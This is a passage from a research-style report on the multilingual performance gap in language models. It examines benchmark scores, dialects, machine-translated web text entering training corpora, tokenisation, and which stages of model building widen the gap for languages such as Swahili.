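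| Language | Share of pages (%) | Score expected from the line | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 0.003 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Guarani | 0.001 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Quechua | 0.001 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

Maltese has the same share of pages as Kinyarwanda but scores far above what the line predicts. Burkert and colleagues suggest this is because Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which brings carefully translated texts and steady institutional support. A modest amount of good translated text may therefore help a model much more than expected from its size.

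Guarani and Quechua score about 0.1 lower than the line predicts. Shares this small are unreliable, and models may do about equally badly in any language below a certain amount of text. According to the paper, both languages also vary considerably between dialects, which would divide their text further.

Other studies find the same general link. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) tested three models' knowledge about languages rather than their ability to use them, and accuracy rose with a language's resource class in the scheme of Joshi and colleagues. *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 2 produced better translations for languages with more training text and worse ones for more distant languages. Extra text seemed to help the distant languages most.

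Developers can't easily close the gap between high- and low-resource languages by aiming to treat them equally. Chen and Jumelet tested the grammar of TinyAya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model whose developers say it supports languages more equally. It did well for its size, but its scores were still strongly skewed towards high-resource languages.

A language's share of Common Crawl only approximates how much of its text a model has seen. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) compared models from OpenAI and Google on Hausa and on Fongbe, a language of Benin with very little text online. The differences most likely came from the training data, but outsiders can't check because neither company publishes which languages are in its data. The correlation could be higher or lower if it were measured with the true amounts of training text.

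### Dialects and everyday writing

Most tests use standard, edited language, but many people don't write that way. Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023), in *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, tested translation systems on 30 dialects of seven languages, including 16 varieties of Arabic. They scored each dialect as a percentage of the best-scoring variety of the same language, then looked for factors that predicted the drop in score. In the table, a positive correlation means that dialects with more of a factor tended to score higher.

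| Quality of the dialect or its speakers | Translating into the dialect | Translating from the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Similar vocabulary to the best-scoring variety | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Income per person | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Number of speakers | 0.04 | −0.13 |

Systems did better on dialects that resembled a variety they already handled, and the number of speakers made almost no difference. Losses were larger when systems translated into a dialect than from one. A system can often infer the meaning of an unfamiliar word, but it tends to write the standard form. Systems that were better at the standard language lost more on its dialects, most clearly in Finnish.

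Speech recognition on 33 dialects followed the same pattern. Systems made more errors on dialects whose vocabulary was less like the standard form's, and for multilingual systems the correlation between similarity and errors was −0.70. All these systems date from 2023 or earlier, and today's models should do better overall. The cause of the losses probably remains, because dialects have less text than the standard form and depend on what models learn from the standard form.

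Informal writing is hard even for recent models. In LiT, 22 model versions had an average pass rate of 30.8% on slang and casual English, compared with 61.5% on sentences that test literal meaning.

| Model | Literal meaning (%) | Informal text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.5 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 81.2 | 45.0 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters (OpenAI, open) | 55.7 | 7.8 |

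Model versions that reason at length often did worse on informal text than on other text. Skorobogat and colleagues suggest that these versions overcomplicate simple remarks and lose the casual tone. Because the informal texts are originally in English, the test measures whether a model can translate English slang into other languages, not how well it understands a Hausa speaker's own slang or spelling.

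M-GATE includes only languages with settled spelling, an authority that defines correct usage, and limited variation between dialects. These rules make the answers clear, but they also limit its low-resource scores to relatively well-standardised languages. Scores would probably be lower in a language without settled spelling, such as Wolof.

People often type languages such as Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, especially on phones. Anthropic advises users to write in a language's native script for the best results. This implies that models do worse on romanised text, but Anthropic gives no figure for the difference. The tokeniser may be one cause, since it splits romanised words into pieces that the model has rarely seen in that language.

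Mixing languages seems to hurt performance too. Caciolai and colleagues cite a test of telecoms agents in English and Arabic in which the performance gaps widened when conversations could use both languages freely. M-GATE also mixes languages slightly, pairing English instructions with sentences in other languages. Burkert and colleagues chose this partly because many products do the same, and partly because instructions in the other language led to more answers that their software couldn't read.

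### Consistency and invented facts

A model can be unreliable because it answers differently each time or because it makes the same mistakes every time. M-GATE's grammar test found the first problem. Burkert and colleagues ran each model three times on the same 100 sentences, and in a typical language the best run beat the worst by 22 percentage points, about twice the gap expected from chance alone.

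The gaps in the agent test were mostly of the second kind. For most agents, the tasks lost outside English failed each time, so extra attempts did not recover them. A user who gets a wrong result in Turkish may therefore gain little by asking again, although the same request might have worked in English.

A model's manner of answering may also vary by language. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a newsletter post about multilingual products, describes research that Anthropic published in July 2026. In Russian and English, Claude tended to be rigorous and to challenge the user's assumptions. In Arabic it was brief and deferential, and in Indonesian it carried out requests without mentioning its own uncertainty. The post doesn't report how large the differences were. If they are substantial, Claude warns users less often in Indonesian than in English that an answer may be wrong.

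The evidence on invented facts is indirect. LiT deducts 25 points for each critical error, a category that includes invented content, complete loss of meaning and errors that affect safety. Strong open models averaged more than 88 points on high-resource chains and less than 50 on low-resource ones. If scoring starts at 100, an average below 50 is equivalent to more than two critical errors per text. Inventions account for some of the lost points, but the score doesn't show how many.

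*Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on school-type factual questions, such as the difference between a simile and a metaphor, and counted how many of the expected terms appeared in its answers. Answers in languages with more speakers were longer and contained more of these terms. The results for the smallest languages varied widely. A missing term shows that an answer is incomplete, not that the model made something up, so a short answer in a small language could contain fewer made-up claims than a long one in English.

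## Do weak models add bad text to the next corpus?

Models write worst in the languages with the least text, and people publish some of what the models write. When a crawler collects those pages, one model's errors become training text for the next. There is good evidence that faulty machine text is already online in small languages, but nobody appears to have measured how much it harms the models trained on it.

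### How the loop works

1. A translator or chatbot that has seen little of a language writes faulty text in it.
2. Someone publishes the text, often without being able to read it.
3. A crawler collects the page.
4. The page passes the filters, as most of the Slovak content farm did even under stricter thresholds.
5. The next model trains on the page and learns some of its errors.

A site that translates the same English articles into many languages adds about the same amount of text to each. The table shows how adding 1 billion tokens of such text would change four corpora. The Swahili size comes from MADLAD-400 and the others from HPLT 3.0.

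| Language | Tokens before (billions) | Machine share after (%) | Faulty sentences in the long run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16,500 | 0.006 | 5.0 |
| French | 584 | 0.17 | 5.0 |
| Basque | 3.2 | 24 | 6.6 |
| Swahili | 0.77 | 56 | 11.5 |

The last column rests on two invented assumptions. A model trained on clean text writes 5% faulty sentences in any language, and a model trained on faulty text also reproduces the faults in its corpus as often as they occur there. If machine text makes up a share s of the corpus, then

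next model's error rate = 5% + s × last model's error rate

In Swahili the rate rises from 5% to 7.8%, then 9.4%, and settles at 5% ÷ (1 − s), or 11.5%, where s is the machine-written share of the corpus. It levels off because the text people wrote stays in the corpus, and it would keep rising only if the machine-written share kept growing.

Languages with little web text may also end up with a larger share of machine text. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that if machine text grows in proportion to ordinary web text, every language will have about the same share. They find it more plausible that machine text will follow population, because AI makes writing cheap everywhere, while the amount of human-written web text depends on wealth. Languages with many speakers and few web pages would then have the highest shares of machine text.

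Machine translation certainly produces enough text to do this. Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month, according to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026). If people published one millionth of that in one small language, they would add 12 million words a year, more than twice the 5 million that Zamir and colleagues set as the limit for "extremely low-resource" languages.

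### How much web text comes from machine translation

In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) looked for sentences that appear on the web in several languages. They took translated sentence pairs that other researchers had found in Common Crawl and joined them into groups, so that "hello", "hola" and "olá" form a group of three. The groups contained 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

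In English, 9.4% of all sentences had at least one translation, and in French 17.5% did. These figures include original sentences and human translations as well as machine translations. The number of languages a sentence appears in is a better clue to machine translation, since few people would pay a translator to put an ordinary web page into ten languages. A program that rates translations gave them an average score of 74.5 when the sentence appeared in only two languages and 68.3 when it appeared in eight or more. Sentences in eight or more languages scored lower in all eight translation directions tested.

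Sentences in the ten languages with the least text belonged to sets of translations covering 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten languages with the most text. Most translated text in the smaller languages is therefore probably machine translation.

The original articles tend to be poor too. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and "conversation and opinion" made up 22.5% of the sentences with one translation but 40.1% of the sentences in the largest groups. When the team searched online for 100 sentences from the largest groups, most came from articles that took little effort to write, such as six tips for new boat owners. Someone probably produced these articles in English to earn advertising money and then translated them in bulk.

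Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of the whole web in lower-resource languages. For the smallest of these languages, this is an inference, because they could calculate the translated share for only 54 of the 90 languages. The software that paired the sentences is more likely to select machine translations than human ones, which could exaggerate the result. The study leaves out languages that no translation software covered, and its crawls date from 2017 to 2020, before chatbots were common.

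*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that a classifier labelled 3.3% of the English documents in HPLT 2.0 as machine-translated. This figure is not comparable with the 9.4%, which counts sentences rather than documents and includes originals, and it does not measure machine translation in Yoruba or Basque.

### Wikipedias that nobody checks

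The clearest examples come from small editions of Wikipedia. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, a 2025 MIT Technology Review article, reports that volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. These estimates are rough, but they come from people who looked at the pages, whereas Thompson and colleagues inferred the source of the text from patterns.

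In September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee agreed to close the Wikipedia in Greenlandic, an official language with about 60,000 speakers. According to the decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translators had often produced nonsense, which the one active administrator had to find and delete. The committee also cited the lack of a community and an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland, so bad translations were only part of the reason.

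Eurac Research's *Greenland* points out that many of the pages looked like Greenlandic to people who didn't know the language. An automatic filter could make the same mistake, since it mostly checks for typical letter sequences and common words. The article adds that Greenlandic was already under pressure from Danish, which dominates upper secondary schools and public administration. A website full of errors is therefore one of several threats to the language, and probably not the largest.

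Errors on Wikipedia can easily reach a model. MIT Technology Review cites an estimate that in 2020 Wikipedia supplied more than half the training data for some translation models in languages such as Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona. In 2022 a German team found that Wikipedia was the only easily accessible online source for 27 languages. Bad articles can also weaken cleaning rules that developers base on Wikipedia, as happened with Dagbani.

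Editors can break the loop by catching bad text before it is crawled. *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a report that editors restricted some paid contributors after finding invented content in their AI translations of articles. Such checking requires people who can read the language and have time to do it. Where they exist, even a tiny Wikipedia edition can be useful. National Geographic's *How do you save a language from extinction?* gives Wikipedia some credit for the revival of Inari Sámi, a language of Finland that had almost disappeared by the 1990s.

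### Does training on machine text do harm?

To settle this question, researchers could train two models on a small language's real web text, one with the machine text left in and one with it removed. Jarvis and colleagues note that most experiments on "model collapse", the decline of models trained on other models' output, use theoretical models, tightly controlled datasets or high-resource languages.

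In one theoretical model, cutting a loss by a factor of ten normally takes ten times as much data, but takes 100 times as much if 10% of the data is synthetic. However, the most extreme declines in model quality tend to come from experiments that replace all the real text with model output in each round of training, which is not how web corpora grow. Some later work found that models stabilise after a few rounds.

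Jarvis and colleagues also ran a small test with OpenAI's GPT-2. They measured how predictable sentences in several languages were to the model, then added sentences it had generated. The generated text made all the languages look more predictable and more alike, with the largest shifts in Swedish and Polish. They call the result preliminary. They did not train a new model on the mixture, and neither Swedish nor Polish is short of text.

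Experiments that compare translated with native training text come closer to answering this question. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, the Indonesian and Tamil study described earlier, also tested whether each model could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The table gives the accuracy of the largest models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training text | Indonesian (%) | Tamil (%) |
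|---|---|---|
| Native only | 57.4 | 70.9 |
| Translated only | 49.7 | 62.8 |
| Translated, then some native | 54.5 | 72.8 |

The model trained on translated Indonesian learned no grammar that the test could detect. Results were less consistent at other model sizes, and the mid-sized Tamil model did slightly better when trained on translated text than on native text.

*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) covers models trained on text translated in the opposite direction, into English. These models were worse at predicting native English and at recognising grammatically acceptable sentences. Better translation software improved their prediction but not their grammar, so fluent translation may not remove the problem.

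### When translated text helps

The last row of the table is also evidence that translated text can help. The Tamil model in that row was trained first on 4.8 billion tokens of translated text, then on half as much native text as the native-only model. It did better than the native-only model on grammar and at predicting new Tamil. The translator was poor, scoring 4.6 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 38.7 for Indonesian. Training on native text afterwards seems to have corrected some of what the model learned from the translations.

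Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *MultiSynt/MT*. They translated 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. They then trained models with about 2 billion parameters on either this text or ordinary web text from HPLT 2.0.

Across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations needed only 28 billion tokens to match the others at 100 billion, and scored about 15% higher when they too had trained on 100 billion. Idahl and colleagues point out that the better English source could account for the whole gain. Many of the tests are also translated from English, so they favour models trained on text about the same subjects.

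Models trained on native text did better throughout on tests written by Norwegians, which involved completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster. Evidence on fluency is mixed. An AI judge rated models trained on translations at least as fluent as those trained on native text, but human judges preferred the native-text models in five of six languages. There were only 482 human judgements, about half of them in Swedish.

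Nobody has tested the method on the languages where it would make the most difference. The new corpus has 182 times as much Maltese and 153 times as much Irish as HPLT 3.0, but the main comparison covers only high- and medium-resource languages. Oepen and colleagues, who released over 3 trillion tokens of similar translations, also called for deeper study of the risks.

Even the poor Tamil translations helped, so translator quality alone doesn't explain why some cases were helpful and others harmful. Two other differences seem more important. The developers chose good English articles to translate, while bulk translations on the web often start from poor ones. The developers also knew which text was native, so they could train on it last. On the web, machine text is mixed with native text and rarely labeled, so a developer would first have to tell them apart.

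To detect machine-translated text, developers could look for sentences that exist in many languages at once, as Thompson and colleagues suggest. However, a detector trained on little text in a language may discard unusual but genuine writing. Idahl and colleagues marked their corpus as synthetic, but warn that later crawls may collect it and feed it to new translation systems. The label helps only if it stays with the text when people copy it.

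### Speakers who switch to English or stay away

Users' behavior can create a second feedback loop. If a chatbot answers badly in someone's language, that person may use it less or write to it in English. Developers then get fewer conversations in that language to learn from and have less reason to spend money on the language.

There is some evidence that people switch to English when they use chatbots. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free chatbot from April to September 2024. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mostly in English was larger than the estimated share of the population who know English. In Europe and the Americas, it was generally smaller. African languages were almost absent from the conversations.

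They also compared how often people used each language with how well 15 models scored on an exam translated into it. Where scores were below about 65%, people rarely used the language, whatever the score, and even Arabic appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that level, use rose with the score. Scores in African languages averaged 41%.

This doesn't prove that poor answers made people switch. People who used a chatbot regularly in 2024 were probably more likely than their neighbours to know English, and the languages with high scores are mostly European. The models have also improved since then. A count of current conversations could show whether speakers of Yoruba or Swahili return to their own languages as answers improve.

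It is harder to establish whether people use AI less because of language, since countries with low-resource languages also tend to have lower incomes and poorer internet access. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes using Microsoft's estimates of AI use in 147 countries and economies. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries where a low-resource language dominates, compared with 21.3% elsewhere.

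After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, a gap of 2.1 points remained. Without the language disadvantage, use in these countries would be about 20% higher (margin of error 4% to 38%). Language would then explain about 2 points of the 11-point gap between the two groups.

Even this estimate is uncertain. Two of the four statistical methods gave results compatible with no effect, and the adjustment left the equivalent of only 21 countries for comparison. The adjustment did not account for education or literacy. Assigning each country a single language is also crude. Benin and Côte d'Ivoire both have French as their official language, but the study puts Benin in the high-resource group and Côte d'Ivoire in the low-resource one.

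*Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), however, reports that among people already online, 23% used AI in 15 economies with low internet access, compared with 20% in other countries. In Zambia, 34% of people online used AI, compared with 12% of the whole population. Lack of internet access therefore limits AI use in these places more visibly than language does. But those who get online first are often richer, better educated and more comfortable in English, so people who get online later may face a language barrier that these figures don't show.

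If the second loop were strong, the gap in use should widen over time. Misra and colleagues found no significant change between 2024 and 2025 after adjustment, though a year is a short time in which to detect a change.

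## Do the losses multiply, and at which stage is most lost?

Most of Swahili's gap with English exists before any software sorts or cleans the text, and later stages change the gap much less. The Swahili figures therefore don't support the claim by Wali and colleagues that a shortage of text at the start grows at each later step. Smaller languages, and those that software mistakes for a larger neighbour, can fare worse.

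### Swahili and English from end to end

Swahili suits this comparison because it has many speakers, uses the Latin alphabet and appears in most multilingual tests.

| Measure | English | Swahili | English ÷ Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 1.5 billion | 200 million | 7.5 |
| Pages in one monthly crawl | 880 million | 294,000 | 3,000 |
| Words after language identification and cleaning | 11.5 trillion | 570 million | 20,000 |
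| Tokens per word (Gemma's tokeniser) | 1.31 | 1.84 | 0.7 |
| Share of an example training mixture (%) | 60 | 0.006 | 10,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2's exam score, as a percentage of its English score | 100 | 99.2 | 1.01 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives about 3 trillion, but this product is meaningless because the gap in words already includes the gap in pages. We can find what a stage added by dividing its ratio by the previous stage's ratio, but only if both count the same thing.

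The step from speakers to pages passes this test because it compares pages per speaker, and English has about 400 times as many as Swahili. The figure of 200 million Swahili speakers comes from *Here's how Swahili has become the most spoken language in Africa* (Mugane, 2022), and most of them speak it as a second language. The Swahili page count comes from a post about the January 2026 crawl by abumafrim (2026), a researcher at the University of Pretoria. Swahili pages had risen by 45% in a month, so a month earlier the ratio of English to Swahili pages would have been about 4,300 instead of 3,000. The English page count is 42% of the 2.1 billion pages that Common Crawl reports for its February crawl.

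The step from pages to words seems to widen the gap by a factor of 6.7, but the two counts aren't comparable because the pages come from one crawl and the words from about 96. The English word count is also an estimate. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* derives it from the 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb, the English counterpart of FineWeb2, by assuming 1.3 tokens per word.

French offers a fairer check, because the same pipeline processed the French and Swahili text in *FineWeb2*.

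| Comparison | Pages in one crawl | Documents after cleaning | Words after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| French ÷ Swahili | 330 | 300 | 390 |
| English ÷ French | 9 | – | 52 |

The gap between French and Swahili hardly changed. Nearly all the apparent widening is between English and French, and much of it probably comes from how the English corpus, FineWeb, was built. Like the English part of HPLT 3.0, FineWeb removes near-copies of a page only within each crawl, while FineWeb2 removes them across all crawls. The comparison between French and Swahili is still rough, because FineWeb2 stops at April 2024 and Swahili's share of the web has changed since then.

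The token figures come from each language's Wikipedia, not from the same passage in both languages. Swahili tends to put more into one word, so it probably needs less than the table's 40% extra tokens to express the same content. Across the nine tokenisers in the FineWeb2 comparison, Swahili needed 15% to 59% more tokens per word than English. Counting in tokens makes the gap in text look smaller, at about 14,000 times instead of 20,000 times.

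Few developers publish the share they give to Swahili, so the mixture in the table is an example. It gives English 60% of the tokens and divides the rest in FineWeb2's proportions, where Swahili has 0.015% by file size. Apertus also gave about 40% to languages other than English. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, Swahili would get about 0.9 billion, or nearly one pass through its text.

Other mixtures change the ratio far more. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), which continued training existing models on African languages, used 1.07 billion tokens each of English and Swahili. It found up to 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili by adding two other corpora to FineWeb2, although the three probably overlap. A ratio of 1 was possible because the project used only a tiny fraction of the available English and the models had already learned from English in their original training.

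Giving each language an equal share of tokens doesn't correct wrong language labels. Moroccan Arabic also got 1.07 billion tokens, all from FineWeb2, where native speakers judged only 4% of the sampled documents to be Moroccan Arabic. Unless the team relabelled that text, most of those tokens were not Moroccan Arabic. The labels also distort rankings of African languages, because FineWeb2 has about twice as many documents labelled Moroccan Arabic as Swahili. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) ranks Swahili fourth among African languages and finds that all African languages together supply less than 0.5% of the documents.

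The losses can't be multiplied through to the exam score, because text and accuracy are measured on different scales. The score also depends heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, scored 94.0% as high in Swahili as in English. Across seven open models, *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 0.472 for languages in class 2 of the scheme of Joshi and colleagues, which includes Swahili, and 0.696 for class 5, which includes English. The ratio is about 1.5. Swahili may do better than its class, since *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) found that Swahili's gap was relatively small for a class 2 language, while Xhosa's was larger.

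### What each stage does to the gap

Researchers have tested some stages by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed, and the table gives one such comparison for each. The sections "What do cleaning rules designed for English do to other languages?" and "What does pre-training do with a language's small share of the data?" describe the cleaning and mixture experiments in full.

| Stage | What differed | Result | Effect on the gap |
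|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | No controlled comparison | Estimates of the whole web disagree | Unknown |
| Language identification | A classifier for 176 languages or GlotLID | GlotLID gave better models in high-resource languages and slightly worse ones in low-resource languages | Slight amplification |
| Cleaning | With or without quality rules | Scores rose 2.6 points in three high-resource languages and 1.5 in three with less text | Passed on, or slight amplification |
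| Tokenisation | Llama's tokeniser or one trained on Spanish | The gap between English and Spanish fell from 5.0 points to 1.1 on one test and from 14.3 to 11.8 on another | Amplification by the shared tokeniser |
| Pre-training mixture | Natural proportions or UniMax | UniMax closed most of the gap in loss between English and Yoruba | Attenuation by UniMax |
| Fine-tuning | English puzzles or equal shares of 11 languages | English's lead over Swahili grew by 8.6 points or 3.1 | Amplification, greater with English only |

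The language identification result comes from *FineWeb2*, whose team chose GlotLID anyway because it covers many more languages. Languages that only GlotLID recognises would otherwise have had no text in the dataset.

The Spanish result comes from *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), which trained models with 1 billion parameters on one language each. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, a Spanish tokeniser raised the Spanish score from 52.7% to 56.6%, closing 78% of the gap with English, which scored 57.7%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it closed only 17% of the gap. Science questions depend more on facts in the training text, and the two corpora did not contain the same facts. With 3 billion parameters, the Spanish model with its own tokeniser was still 4.4 points behind the English model on HellaSwag.

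These gains are much larger than the 0.2 points from the parity-aware tokeniser of Foroutan and colleagues, probably partly because a better tokeniser fits more text into the same number of tokens. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compared tokenisers using 39 models trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. A fairer tokeniser fitted 20% to 48% more text into the same token budget, and accuracy rose by 5.2 points on average in German and 2.3 in English.

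Developers can usually train on all the Swahili text they have, whichever tokeniser they use, so the Spanish and German results probably overstate how much a new tokeniser would help with Swahili.

*The Script Tax* (2026) compares the same content written in different scripts. Text in the script that the tokeniser splits more finely took about 3.4 times as many tokens, was processed 16.5 times more slowly, and needed up to 47.1% more bits per character to predict. The models had probably also seen much less text in that script, so the worse predictions may come partly from scarcity. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) found only a weak correlation between token counts and scores in Bengali and English (−0.23), which corresponds to about 5% of the variation.

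### American English from corpus to output

The fullest attempt to follow one imbalance through the stages of building a model compares American and British English. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, collected 1,813 pairs of variant forms, such as American "catalog" and British "catalogue". They counted these forms in six pre-training corpora and 21 fine-tuning datasets, and measured how nine tokenisers split them.

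DIALIGN, a scoring method built for longer text, breaks a text into runs of two to five words, looks up how common each run is in American and in British books, and adds up the evidence for each side. On 1,500 news passages, half from each country, it was right 93% of the time. It errs towards American, misreading about 10% of the British passages and 4% of the American ones.

| Stage | Measure | Result |
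|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | American share of spellings in six corpora | 73% to 87% |
| Fine-tuning data | American share of 28.9 million forms | 76% |
| Preference and safety data | American share of forms | 81% |
| Tokenisers | Extra tokens for British spellings | −0.7% to 5.4% |
| Tokenisers | Extra tokens for British vocabulary | 12.7% to 18.7% |
| Prediction | Models with a higher loss on the British form | 10 of 10 |
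| Output | Answers that DIALIGN classed as American, average of ten models | 74% formal, 72% informal |

The ratio of American to British English hardly changes between web text and the models' answers, as measured by DIALIGN. It classed about 74% of the text in two large web corpora as American, and about the same share of the models' answers.

The models' predictions are some evidence of amplification. Nayeem and Rafiei wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form and kept those with equal numbers of tokens, so longer words could not explain the result. All ten models assigned the British sentence a lower probability. In all five model families, the difference was larger after fine-tuning than before. Nayeem and Rafiei caution that only a controlled experiment could show that fine-tuning caused the increase.

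An imbalance can outlast the project that produced it when a later model reuses the same vocabulary. StableLM 2, a small model from a British company, has the same vocabulary as GPT-4's tokeniser and splits every form in the list in the same way. Asking for British English reduced the American share of StableLM 2's formal answers only from 74% to 70%, while the same request reduced GPT-4o's share from 79% to 45%. StableLM 2 is much smaller than GPT-4o, so the tokeniser may have little to do with the difference.

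British English is not scarce. It accounts for roughly a quarter of the spelling pairs in corpora of hundreds of billions of tokens, and the models understand it almost perfectly. So the stable ratio doesn't show that the pipeline would treat Swahili as evenly. But the design could be reused for a pair such as Spanish and Galician, where one language is small and software often confuses the two.

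### Dividing the gap among its causes

Uppadhyay and colleagues started from the final scores. They ran seven open models on 15 tests in 63 languages and fitted a regression that treats each score as the sum of effects from the model, the test and the language. After accounting for the model and test, a typical language scored about 8 to 9 points above or below the average.

A language's resource class, script, family and distance from English together explained 79% of this difference on knowledge tests and 92% on reasoning tests. The strongest single predictor was how closely a model's internal representation of a language resembled its representation of English. An increase of one standard deviation in this similarity was associated with 6.5 more points on knowledge tests and 9.4 more on reasoning tests.

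This regression provides only limited evidence about causes. Script and family are categories, and with only 63 languages some categories contain very few, so these variables can easily explain a lot of the variation. The resemblance to English is also partly a result of training, since a model trained on more Swahili text will represent Swahili better. A developer can't increase that resemblance directly, and including it in the regression may hide the effect of the amount of text.

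*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* tested how much worse models understood evidence when it was not in English. Languages with more tokens per word had larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.455 across 16 languages. Once the study adjusted for resource class, this correlation fell to 0.10, and the correlation between non-Latin script and the gap was only 0.12. This suggests that the amount of text explains most of the apparent effect of tokenisation, though the causes are hard to separate with so few languages.

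In a second regression in the same study, however, tokens per word and non-Latin script had large estimated effects of almost equal size and opposite sign (0.94 and −0.95). Languages with non-Latin scripts usually need more tokens per word, so a regression on 16 languages can't separate the two effects. The small correlations after adjustment are just as uncertain.

The benefit of more training data may also depend on a language's distance from English. *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* found this interaction in a regression on about 122,000 translated sentences, but the result is less certain than it looks because those sentences cover far fewer languages. If the interaction is real, no fixed percentage of the gap is due to data or to distance, and a simple product of losses is the wrong model.

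*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) divides the gap on reasoning tests among three steps: understanding the question, reasoning, and writing the final answer. One intervention removes errors of understanding, and another takes the answer straight from the model's reasoning so that mistakes in the final write-up don't count. To allow for interactions, the paper averages each intervention's benefit over both orders in which the two can be applied, which is called a Shapley decomposition.

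In an invented example, a model scores 80% in English and 60% in Swahili. Help with understanding raises the Swahili score to 72%, taking the answer from the reasoning raises it to 62%, and both together raise it to 75%. The help with understanding adds 12 points if applied first and 13 if applied second, an average of 12.5. Taking the answer from the reasoning adds 2 or 3 points, an average of 2.5. The remaining 5 points of the 20-point gap are attributed to reasoning. The same arithmetic could divide a gap among the stages of building a model, but it would need models trained with every combination of old and improved stages, which for six stages means 64 models.

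### Three accounts of the gap

If losses compound, each stage adds to the loss, and a language ends up much worse off than its share of the web would suggest. The evidence for this is good for languages that software confuses with others, and for mixtures like the one estimated for Llama 3.1, where English's lead over the smaller languages grew about 19-fold. English-only fine-tuning widens the gap further, and Shani and colleagues list tokenisation as one of the main stages where developers can widen or narrow it. The evidence is weaker for languages that the software handles reasonably well, such as Swahili.

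If the later stages mostly pass the shortage on, the gap depends on how much people publish and how much the crawler finds. The French and Swahili figures fit this account, as does the stable share of American English. The gap in pages per speaker is about 400-fold, and no processing stage in the Swahili chain clearly changed it by anywhere near that much. Having more speakers also doesn't always mean having more text. Chang and colleagues point out that one multilingual model was trained on over 7,000 times as much Norwegian as Quechua, although Quechua has more native speakers.

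If transfer makes up for most of the shortage of text, the shortage matters much less than it seems. Claude Fable 5.2's Swahili score is the best evidence that it does. Lundin and colleagues also found smaller gaps in elementary maths than in geography and economics, as we would expect if reasoning transfers and local knowledge does not. But they found small gaps in "global facts" too, and translation tests show much larger gaps when a model has to write. Transfer therefore seems to explain exam scores better than it explains the quality of written Swahili.

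These accounts can each be true for different languages and tasks. For Swahili, the largest loss comes before language identification, somewhere between people speaking the language and their pages reaching the crawl. Estimates of the whole web are too poor to show how much of this loss the crawler causes. Transfer from other languages then hides much of the loss in exam scores. For a language like Venetian or Moroccan Arabic, language identification may lose more text than any other processing stage.

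### Where money would help

The accounts imply different spending priorities. If losses compound, software is the cheapest thing to fix, because one better classifier or cleaning rule helps many languages and improves every later stage. For example, Meister and colleagues used nine measurements, taken in each language without training a model, to judge which of two tokenisers would give the better predictions on average across languages, and they were right 89% of the time. The best tokeniser on average is still a compromise, because 16 of the 54 came first in at least one language and none came first in all.

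For Swahili, however, software repairs can bring only a limited gain. Even if everything that FineWeb2's confidence cut-off removed had been good Swahili, recovering it would give only 2.8 times as much text. By the ATLAS formula, that would reduce the part of the loss due to limited data by about 23%, and the true benefit would be smaller.

If most of the shortage carries through to later stages, money should go to new text, through scanning books, recording and transcribing speech, and paying people to write. This is slower than relying on transfer from other languages, and it has to be repeated for each language. If transfer makes up for most of the shortage, a developer should start from a large multilingual model and pay for what a model can't learn from English text, mainly grammar, idioms and local knowledge. Tests that require writing also become more useful in that case, because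 exam scores no longer distinguish a model that writes good Swahili from one that only reads it.

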